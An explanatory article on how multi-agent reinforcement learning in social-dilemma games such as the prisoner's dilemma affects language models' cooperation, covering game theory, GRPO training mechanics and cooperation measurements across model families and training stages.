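# Multi-agent reinforcement learning of language models and its effect on cooperation

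## Games, training methods and measures of cooperation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a language model further by having it play games with copies of itself or with other agents. An algorithm adjusts the model to make behavior that earned more reward more likely. This training could preserve the cooperation the model showed beforehand, erode it, or make it conditional on how the partner behaves.

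Agents built on language models increasingly meet agents that work for someone else. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) gives the example of web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of the sites offline. Each crawler's owner had a reason to download quickly, but none of them gained when a site went offline. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

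### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the best-known social dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect (the selfish action). Each cell in the table lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story that gave the game its name, in which a prosecutor tempts two suspects, held in separate cells, to confess and incriminate each other.

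If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, and since the game is symmetric, so does Column. Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

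A little algebra shows the conflict more exactly. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's expected payoff with these numbers is

1 + 4q − p − pq.

Raising p lowers Row's payoff, whatever q is, because every term containing p has a minus sign. But if both players raise their probabilities together, so that p = q, the payoff becomes 1 + 3p − p², which rises from 1 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1.

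Repeating the game changes the players' incentives, because each can respond to the other's last move. A player using tit-for-tat, the simplest such strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates scores 30 points, while one who always defects scores 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Tit-for-tat is a form of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not.

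A player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32, since no round remains in which tit-for-tat could retaliate. If both players know which round is the last, both should defect in it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't influence what happens in the last, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people rarely play this way except in the final few rounds, and that the argument rests on strong assumptions about what each player knows about the other's rationality.

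When the players don't know which round is the last, the unravelling cannot start. With the payoffs above, if the chance of another round is always at least two-thirds, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation. Cooperation is therefore possible but not inevitable, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. The existence of both equilibria doesn't determine which one a learning process will reach.

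Experimenters mostly fix the number of rounds for convenience. Piche and colleagues use ten rounds and report that randomizing the number made no difference to training. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a hundred rounds to approximate an endless game. It studies small sequence models rather than full language models.

Social dilemmas are one kind of mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The sale of a used car is also a mixed-motive game, since buyer and seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. In fully cooperative games, such as the card game Hanabi, all players share a single score and the only difficulty is coordination. In zero-sum games, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two sides have nothing to gain by cooperating. Examples are noughts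 and crosses and Kuhn poker, a miniature poker with three cards. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on both. A model that becomes ruthless at Kuhn poker has therefore not passed up any chance to cooperate, and it takes a separate experiment to find out whether the habit carries over into mixed-motive games.

### How a language model plays

A language model plays a game by exchanging text with a program. The program describes the rules, the model's role and the history so far, and the model replies. In the set-up of Liu and colleagues, the reply contains some reasoning followed by an action. The program extracts the action, updates the state of the game and writes the next prompt. In games with communication, the model also writes a message that the program passes to the other player.

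In Trust-and-Split, a game from Piche and colleagues, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, the other at 1. Each sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want to keep. If the claims add up to more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them. Before the next round it reveals both hands and both claims, so a player can detect a lie and respond to it. The pair scores highest when both tell the truth and the player with the losing hand claims nothing. Because the winning hand switches between the players from round to round, both benefit over time. In such division games, "greedy play", or taking as much as possible, is the equivalent of defection.

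The wording of the prompt can affect how models play. The prisoner's dilemma very probably appears in the models' training data, so Piche and colleagues leave out the game's name and call the two actions A and B. In a related game, where the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, they instruct each player to "maximize your total points over the whole game". A model that plays greedily may simply be following that instruction. They also found that behaviour is sensitive to the format in which the prompt requests the action, so small differences between experiments that use different prompts may be due to the prompts themselves.

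### From text prediction to game training

Game training comes late in a model's development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides that development into two broad stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model that can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Post-training then refines the base model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on selected examples of the behaviour developers want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics and code.

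Training in games is a further round of reinforcement learning in which the reward is points in the game. The starting model, the checkpoint where this training begins, has usually already learned to follow instructions. Piche and colleagues start most of their runs from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Liu and colleagues start from both pretrained base models and an instruction-tuned model. Any cooperation in a starting model could come from the human writing in pre-training or from manners learned in post-training, and an experiment with only one starting model cannot separate the two. Piche and colleagues attribute it to post-training.

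Most of these experiments use some version of the policy gradient. "Policy" is the field's word for the model viewed as a player: for any text it receives, it assigns a probability to every possible reply. One step of training runs as follows. The model plays a batch of games, and it samples its replies, so the same situation leads to different play in different games. The program adds up the points that followed each move. This sum is the return, and later points usually count slightly less than earlier ones. The algorithm then compares the return with a baseline, a figure for what the model could have expected, and the difference is the advantage. Finally it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction

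advantage × gradient of log(probability of the reply).

A positive advantage makes the reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger advantage in either direction causing a larger change. The algorithm uses only the points, with no labels marking moves as cooperative or selfish. It applies the same advantage to every word the model wrote in that turn, including the reasoning and the message.

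Much depends on the baseline. Older methods train a second network to estimate it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with that network, which, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is costly and difficult to train for a large model. It plays a group of games from the same starting point and scores each against the group. Piche and colleagues give all games in a group the same random seed, so that the luck of the deal is equal, and calculate

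advantage of one game = its own return − average return of the other games in the group.

Take four one-round games of the prisoner's dilemma that happen to end in the four possible ways.

| What the model and its partner did | Return | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model defected, partner cooperated | 5 | 1.33 | +3.67 |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| Both defected | 1 | 2.67 | −1.67 |
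| Model cooperated, partner defected | 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 |

The algorithm reinforces cooperation in one of these games and discourages it in another, and does the same for defection. But defection has an average advantage of +1, against −1 for cooperation, and the argument that self-interested training erodes cooperation starts from this difference. In a repeated game, the return also includes later rounds, so retaliation lowers the return from defecting. Had all four games ended in mutual cooperation, each return would have been 3 and each advantage zero, so the points would not have pushed the model toward either action. A model that always cooperates therefore gets no signal from this kind of training until it happens to try something else.

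Versions of GRPO differ in ways that can affect the outcome. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses the common form, which subtracts the group's average return and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the returns are. The four advantages would then be about 1.43, 0.39, −0.65 and −1.17, with their signs and order unchanged. But the division magnifies small differences in groups where all games had nearly the same return. The same method adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which limits how far the model can move from its earlier habits, including cooperative ones. Piche and colleagues set this penalty very low in their two division games and to zero in the prisoner's dilemma, so little besides the points themselves kept their models from changing.

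### Playing against copies and against fixed opponents

In self-play, a model plays against current or earlier copies of itself, so it needs no separate opponent. Liu and colleagues use one set of weights for both players and tell the model in the prompt which player it is. The opponent improves along with the model, so the games stay difficult without anyone designing harder ones. *MARSHAL* (2025) uses the same arrangement for both cooperative and competitive games.

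In self-play, one model plays both sides of a game, but the standard update scales each side's replies only by that side's return. The model gets no credit on one side for points it won on the other, so sharing weights does not by itself train it to treat its opponent well. A designer who wants the model to get that credit must build it into the reward, for example by rewarding each side with the sum of both payoffs. Without such a change, this is naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as a fixed part of the environment. That is at best an approximation when the others are learning too. Opponent-shaping methods instead account for how an agent's actions change what the other player learns.

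The player who moves first at noughts and crosses wins more often. With a shared baseline, this advantage would be counted as skill during self-play, so Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each seat in each game. A model trained by self-play can also become good at beating its latest version but lose its ability to handle older ones. To counter this, Piche and colleagues store earlier copies in some of their runs and draw the opponent from that store about half of the time.

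The alternative is to train against a frozen model, one whose weights do not change during play. The environment is then stationary, and the learner can search for whatever works against that one opponent. Piche and colleagues trained the small Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, run at low reasoning effort. This also tests the frozen model, because it shows how much an opponent trained against it can take from it. Weis and colleagues combine the two approaches by having their agents play half of their games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random.

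### Five measures of cooperation

Researchers report results using several measures, and often call each of them cooperation. The *cooperation rate* is the share of decisions in which a player chooses the designated cooperative action. It is easy to count, but it depends on the partner. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat scores 100% against a player who always cooperates and 10% against one who always defects. *Joint welfare* is the sum of all players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other and 2 when both defect, so the total can be high even when the payoffs are very unequal.

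For negotiation, researchers also measure the *agreement rate*, the share of talks that end in a deal. An agent that accepts every offer gets a perfect rate. The measure is meaningless in Trust-and-Split, where the program divides the coins whether or not the players agree. *Honesty* is the share of messages that match what the sender privately knows. *Exploitability* is how much a selfish partner can gain at an agent's expense, so lower is better. Researchers estimate it by pairing the agent with a greedy player or, as a more severe test, by training a new opponent against a frozen copy of the agent.

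A model's skill at a game can distort all five measures. In the two division games, the versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma that Piche and colleagues tested scored poorly at first and then moved straight to greedy play. Their low initial joint welfare may have reflected trouble with the rules more than unwillingness to share.

Measures of cooperation can disagree within a single round of Trust-and-Split. Suppose Alice holds paper and Bob holds rock, and both truthfully say so. Both then claim all ten coins, so the program gives them five each, worth 50 points to Alice and 5 to Bob. Both players are fully honest, but neither shows restraint in claiming coins, and their joint payoff is 55 out of a possible 100. Piche and colleagues observed this pattern of honest messages followed by greedy claims in models they had trained only on their own payoffs. They also trained a second group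 on the sum of both players' payoffs, which produced cooperators, and paired the two groups, reporting the results as average points per round.

| Pairing | First player | Second player | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |

The cooperators score within a fraction of a point of the maximum when paired with each other, but they are also the easiest to exploit. When a cooperator replaces one player in a greedy pair, joint welfare rises from 55 to about 68, but the cooperator earns only 17.5, compared with 27.5 for the greedy player it replaced.

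## How cooperative language models are before they are trained in games

To show that game training eroded a model's cooperation, researchers need to know how cooperative the model was before training. Early experiments found language models at least as cooperative as people. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested several models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these early models forgave more readily than people do and retaliated less. But newer models range from almost never cooperating to cooperating most of the time, and rewording the prompt can move a single model from one extreme to the other.

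### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against each other, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. They played the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, with arbitrary letters in place of the words "cooperate" and "defect". The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot games, although players have more reason to cooperate over ten rounds than in a single round.

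| Developer | Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Two small Haiku models | 39.3–39.8% |
| | Four larger models | 69.0–71.5% |

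Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation across generations of OpenAI's models. That figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, but Nano models cooperate less than Mini models of the same generation. Between the two generations of Mini models, cooperation fell eightfold, from 50.3% to 6.3%. Cooperation was 48.4% for GPT-5.4, a larger model, so the decline is established only for OpenAI's small models. Google's Flash models became more cooperative over the same period.

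Affonso found that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The developer is still only a rough guide, because OpenAI's models and Google's models each span about 50 points in cooperation. The spread is unlikely to come from some models failing to understand the games, since all 25 score similarly in coordination games and in tests of how many steps ahead they reason.

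Models with similar overall cooperation rates can also use different strategies. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100% and still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, where people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that it may just not apply backward induction. Either way, the two models would begin training against opponents that exploit the last round with very different behavior.

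### One-shot dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested models in four one-shot games, where players have no future rounds to consider. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each player keeps a sum or pays it into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected in all four games, usually in 100% of decisions. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it paid into the pool only about 20% of the time.

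Earlier researchers had attributed this kind of selfishness to reasoning training. But in these experiments, Gemini 3 Flash defected even with its reasoning switched off, and Qwen3-30B, which isn't a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models, which would spread the selfish behavior.

The models cooperated when the rules gave them a selfish reason to. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07 in the one-shot games. The average rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and to 0.80 with binding contracts, under which players pay each other for particular actions. Reputation raised it much less, to 0.32 when players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's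 record, and to 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperating by their own gain.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually displace lower-scoring ones. In the one-shot games, the average payoff fell to 0.02 as the more cooperative GPT-4o died out. In the repeated games, it rose to 0.99. The simulation selects among frozen models without training them, but it shows that pressure toward individual payoff can either eliminate cooperation or make it nearly universal, depending on the rules of the game.

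Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in these games, which seems to contradict the 70% cooperation that Affonso reports for Anthropic's larger models. Repetition explains some of the gap, since Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, but it can't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in the last round. The instructions may also matter. Tewolde and colleagues tell each model to maximize its own points, while Affonso's example prompt lists the payoffs and asks for a choice without stating a goal. Neither experiment varied the instruction alone, so the size of its effect is unknown.

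### Cooperation that depends on the words

Language models do not always play selfishly when told to. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, told four older open models that they were rational agents maximizing their own payoff and that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Three of the models still cooperated in all 50 rounds against a copy of themselves. The fourth and smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected in almost every round.

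The two then changed the prompt step by step while keeping the structure of the game. The table gives one player's average cooperation rate.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game and its equilibrium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaves out the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Leaves out the game's name too | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
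| Changes the payoff numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Calls the actions Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Without the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models' cooperation dropped to about half or less and varied widely between runs. The smallest model went from almost no cooperation to a great deal once the prompt no longer identified the game as the prisoner's dilemma, apparently because it had learned to defect in the game of that name.

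One relabelled game is weak evidence, especially since Qwen2.5-72B still cooperated in every round when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos always took its most likely answer instead of sampling at random. They therefore also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Six of these were social dilemmas, in which the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

Reasoning weakened the effect of the prompt's wording. When the prompt that named the game asked the three larger models to think step by step, their average cooperation fell from 100% to no more than about 22%. Each of these models also soon defected when paired with Llama-3-8B, which was defecting. This suggests that they had cooperated with copies of themselves partly because the copies did not defect.

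In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) called the actions Blue and Yellow, and three of their five small open models still cooperated in at least 87% of rounds. Human players in a matching experiment cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. The models' high rates don't necessarily contradict the finding about labels, because the prompt always listed Blue, the cooperative action, first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Piche and colleagues usually start training from, cooperated 100% of the time with both kinds of partner, as would any model that always chose the first option. A high cooperation rate in such a model may be a habit of picking one label, and a later fall may mean only that training broke the habit.

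Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for the origin of the cooperative tendency inside the models. They measured which of the two actions the model favoured after each layer. In Llama-3-8B, the preference for cooperation surged in the late layers, but the last layer largely reversed the surge. In its pretrained base, the surge was stronger and was not reversed. This suggests that the tendency comes from the human writing used in pre-training, contrary to the view of Piche and colleagues that post-training instils it.

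The evidence for that is limited because it comes from internal readings of one small model, and the base model played no games. Such readings do not always match behaviour. On prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-70B's internal readings ended with an 82% lean toward cooperation, but the model almost always defected in actual games with such prompts.

### What ordinary post-training changes

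*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026; not the Liu team behind *SPIRAL*) examines what each stage of training does, using seven families of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. It takes three versions from each family, 21 checkpoints in all: the pretrained base, the version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after further training on preferences or rewards. In four families this last stage was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Two used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and one, DeepSeekMath, used GRPO. No model has more than about 8 billion parameters.

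Copies of each checkpoint played seven games for 200 rounds. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and asked for a high long-run score. It showed either the last two rounds or the last forty. Three of the games are social dilemmas with a simple choice between two actions:

- In the public goods game, each of three or five players keeps one point or contributes it. With three players and one typical setting, everyone earns 1.8 if all contribute and 1.0 if none do, while a lone non-contributor earns 2.2.
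- In the common-pool game, three players take a little or a lot from a shared resource, which yields less per unit the more they take in total.
- In the donation game, a player pays a cost to give a larger total benefit to two others.

The other games are less pure dilemmas. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit all three players. In the assurance game, a project pays off only if enough players join, and nobody gains by staying out when the others have joined. In the trust game, two trustees choose whether to return part of an investor's money. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and the lower claimant receives a bonus at the other's expense, so the cooperative choice is to claim a high amount.

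With forty rounds visible, the base models cooperated more on average than the models from either later training stage in all six two-action games. The gap was widest in the donation game, where average cooperation was about 54% for the base models, 14% after supervised fine-tuning and 10% after the last stage. It was narrowest in the assurance game, where the rates were 87%, 76% and 78%. In the public goods and donation games, each contribution adds to the group's total. Since all players were copies of one model, the post-trained models contributed less and therefore earned less on average than the base models. The traveler's dilemma was the only game in which post-training raised the measure of cooperation, with average claims rising from about 40% of the possible range to more than 60%.

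The central finding of Liu and colleagues is that cooperation falls when the prompt shows more of the past. An earlier paper by an overlapping team had named this effect the memory curse. The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the visible history grows from two rounds to forty, averaged over the six games with two actions.

| Model family | Pretrained base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
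|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

Every post-trained checkpoint cooperated less when given more history, and in six of the seven families the drop was larger than the base model's. Most of this difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The averages are uncertain because there are only seven families. The 95% interval for the extra drop at the supervised stage is roughly 0.2 to 13.7 points, which barely excludes zero, and the interval for the further drop at the last stage includes zero.

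SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action more than 99% of the time in the public goods, common-pool, volunteer's and assurance games, whatever the payoffs. In the traveler's dilemma, however, it claimed close to the minimum, the least cooperative choice. This looks more like a fixed preference for certain answers than a general tendency to cooperate. In the public goods game, five of the seven base models changed their cooperation by no more than 0.3 points across the whole range of payoffs. A model that doesn't respond to payoffs may well not respond to the history of play either, in which case a longer history cannot lower its cooperation. One effect of post-training may therefore have been to make the models respond to the game at all.

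It probably wasn't the whole effect. OLMo-3's base model did respond to incentives, since its cooperation in the volunteer's dilemma fell from 83% to 30% as volunteering became more expensive. Yet a longer history barely changed its cooperation, while it lowered the fine-tuned successor's by 13.5 points. Nemotron-Cascade's base model already cooperated less with a longer history, and the drop grew at both later training stages.

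### Why a one-shot advantage can vanish

Liu and colleagues also tested every checkpoint on single decisions, with no earlier or later rounds. In the public goods game, models that had undergone preference or reward training contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than those with supervised fine-tuning alone. When the game ran for 200 rounds with forty rounds visible, they contributed 0.8 points less often. In the volunteer's dilemma, they volunteered 2.7 points more often in single decisions but 7.3 points less often over repeated rounds, and the difference shifted in this direction in all seven model families. In the other games, the direction of the shift varied between families.

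A one-shot game measures only how a player opens. Repeated play also depends on how it reacts to defection and how readily it returns to cooperating. Suppose a model cooperates with probability a after its partner has cooperated and with probability b after its partner has defected. If it plays a copy of itself, its cooperation rate p settles where

p = a·p + b·(1 − p), which gives p = b / (1 − a + b).

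In a hypothetical example, one model opens with cooperation 90% of the time, then cooperates 95% of the time after its partner cooperates and 10% of the time after its partner defects. A second model opens with cooperation only 70% of the time, but its later rates are 90% and 40%. The first model scores 20 percentage points higher in a one-shot test. In long games where each model plays a copy of itself, however, the first settles at 67% cooperation and the second at 80%, because the first rarely cooperates after a defection. Models sample their answers, so even players that usually cooperate occasionally defect, and each defection can set off a long run of mutual defection.

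Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback may explain the memory curse, but they did not measure how a and b change between training stages. The explanation would fit the effect of a longer history, because a defection that stays in the prompt for forty rounds instead of two has more chances to provoke another.

Feedback cannot be the only cause, because the records lowered cooperation even when the model's choices could not affect them. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues took records from finished public goods games and asked the post-trained models for a single decision, with the record either shown or hidden. When the prompt said that play would probably continue, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22 after the last stage. When the prompt said this was the final round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. A player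 concerned only with its own points would ignore the record in a final round, since contributing then lowers its score by the same amount whatever happened before. The models still contributed less when they saw the record, as a person who resents past treatment might. However, hiding the record also shortens the prompt, which may itself have some effect.

Post-training also made the models' cooperation depend more on the prospect of future rounds, at least in the common-pool game. When told that play would probably continue rather than end, the base models showed restraint 6 percentage points more often, the fine-tuned models 14 points more often, and the models from the last stage of post-training 25 points more often. The same change of wording had little effect on average in the public goods game.

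### A family that became more cooperative again

Liu and colleagues tracked Nemotron-Cascade, an Nvidia model family built on a Qwen base, through four further stages of reinforcement learning, none of which involved a second player. The table shows average cooperation in the six two-action games.

| Stage | One-shot | Two rounds visible | Forty rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
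| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| RL from human feedback | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| RL for following instructions | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| RL on programming | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| RL on software repair | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

The instruction-following stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its replies. Cooperation with forty rounds visible rose by 17 points, enough to reverse the earlier losses. Liu and colleagues do not explain the rise, and nothing in the reward obviously favours cooperation.

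Their data show that before this stage, cooperation with forty rounds visible fell by 12.6 points as the games' incentives turned against it, and afterwards by only 0.8 points. The developers ran this stage with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and step-by-step reasoning is what made the models of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos defect. Weighing the payoffs less may have made the model cooperate more, but it cannot be what kept it cooperative, because after the programming stage its sensitivity to payoffs was back at 12.6 points and its cooperation had hardly fallen. Finding the cause would require repeating the stage with different rewards.

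In the same table, the measured effect of training depends on the test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised this model's cooperation by almost 12 points in one-shot games and by 2 with two rounds visible, but lowered it by 7 with forty. The measured effect depends just as much on the baseline. With forty rounds visible, the final model is 8 points more cooperative than the supervised one and no different from the pretrained base. Most game-training experiments begin with an instruction-tuned model, so they start partway through such a sequence of training stages and measure only later changes.

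Studies of how training in games affects cooperation need a comparison with training that involves no games. In the public goods game with forty rounds visible, preference training raised Zephyr's contributions from 54% to 89%. The GRPO stage of DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, cut its contributions from 36% to 4%, while Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation barely changed during its own mathematics stage. Cooperation can therefore fall as much after reinforcement learning without an opponent as it does in the drift to greedy play under self-play. To attribute such a drift to the games, an experimenter would have to train the same starting model with the same algorithm on a single-player task, then test both versions with the same prompts, partners and visible history.

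## The case that self-interested training erodes cooperation

A model's earlier training determines how cooperative it is when it starts playing for points, but whether it then becomes more or less cooperative depends on the game's payoffs. In a one-shot social dilemma with individual rewards, each player gains by cooperating a little less, whatever the other player does. If this incentive also dominates in repeated games, a model that starts out more cooperative will take longer to become selfish but will end up just as selfish.

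### The pull of the payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with probability p against a partner who cooperates with probability q expects 1 + 4q − p − pq points. A learner that treats its partner as fixed considers only how this payoff changes with p:

rate of change with p = −(1 + q).

The rate is negative for every q. It is −1 against a partner who always defects, because cooperating earns 0 points instead of 1, and −2 against a partner who always cooperates, because cooperating earns 3 points instead of 5. So the more the partner cooperates, the stronger the incentive to defect.

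Training changes p only indirectly, by changing the model's weights. In the simplest policy, a single number θ sets the probability through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the expected push on θ is −p(1 − p)(1 + q). The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is close to 0 or 1, because a player who nearly always makes the same choice rarely tries the alternative. The table gives the push for two equally cooperative players.

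| Both players cooperate | Push on θ |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | −0.02 |
| 90% | −0.17 |
| 50% | −0.38 |
| 10% | −0.10 |

The push toward defection is about one-nineteenth as strong at 99% cooperation as at 50%. Cooperation can therefore look stable for many updates and then fall quickly, so its survival through a short training run is weak evidence that it would last.

### Why sharing weights does not help

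In self-play, both players use the same weights, so any change that makes one more cooperative makes the other more cooperative too. One might expect training to take advantage of this. If both cooperate with probability p, a rise in p affects a player's payoff in two ways:

- through the player's own choices, at the rate −(1 + p)
- through the partner's choices, at the rate 4 − p

The sum is 3 − 2p, which is always positive because it lies between 1 and 3. A method that followed it would therefore lead to full cooperation.

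The standard update scales each seat's replies only by that seat's own return, so it ignores how those replies affect the partner's return. Each seat then contributes −(1 + p) to the update, so sharing weights doubles the push toward defection.

The shift toward defection also depends on the two copies sampling their actions independently. If they always chose the same action, every game would return either 3 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, and the same algorithm would reinforce cooperation. With independent sampling, one copy sometimes defects while the other cooperates, and the defector's return of 5 and the cooperator's return of 0 push the update toward defection.

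### Why repetition is not enough

Repetition makes cooperation pay only if the partner reacts strongly enough to what the player does, and the payoffs show how strong that reaction must be. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the player has cooperated than after the player has defected. A partner that ignores the player's moves has r = 0, and tit-for-tat has r = 1. Defecting gains 1 + q points now. If the partner reacts only to the last move, defecting also lowers its chance of cooperating in the next round by r, and the player loses r(4 − p) points. Leaving aside the slightly lower weight of later points, cooperation pays if

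r(4 − p) > 1 + q.

When both players almost always cooperate, r must exceed two-thirds.

Naive learning does not reliably teach players to reciprocate. While a player's partner ignores its moves, the player does best by defecting whatever the partner has done, so it learns to ignore the partner's moves too. Retaliation could still benefit the player in the long run by teaching the partner to cooperate, but that benefit depends on changes in the partner's weights, which a naive learner treats as fixed.

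When two players already reciprocate strongly, each can earn more by cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which selection by individual payoff made cooperation nearly universal in repeated games, showing that self-interest can preserve cooperation once players respond to one another. The outcome of training therefore depends partly on how the players behave at the start. Weis and colleagues describe this choice between equilibria as one of two main difficulties for independent learners. The other is that each learner's environment changes as the others learn.

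Even established cooperation is fragile, because models that sample their replies sometimes defect by accident. After one such defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round, instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating, until another accident interrupts the pattern.

Results from small neural networks fit this argument. Piche and colleagues cite 1996 experiments in which Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found that such networks tended to learn to always defect. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in later research, agents trained in the ordinary way also kept defecting, but agents that took their opponent's learning into account rediscovered tit-for-tat, which surprised the researchers.

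### Three games and four language models

Unlike small networks, which start training without any concept of cooperation, language models have already learned human social norms from their training data. Piche and colleagues tested whether this difference protects language models from the same failure. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta and Gemma-3-4B from Google.

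Training used the version of GRPO described earlier, with each player rewarded for its own points. Both players shared one set of weights. The original weights stayed fixed, and training updated only a low-rank adapter, a set of additional weights amounting to roughly 0.1% of the model's parameters.

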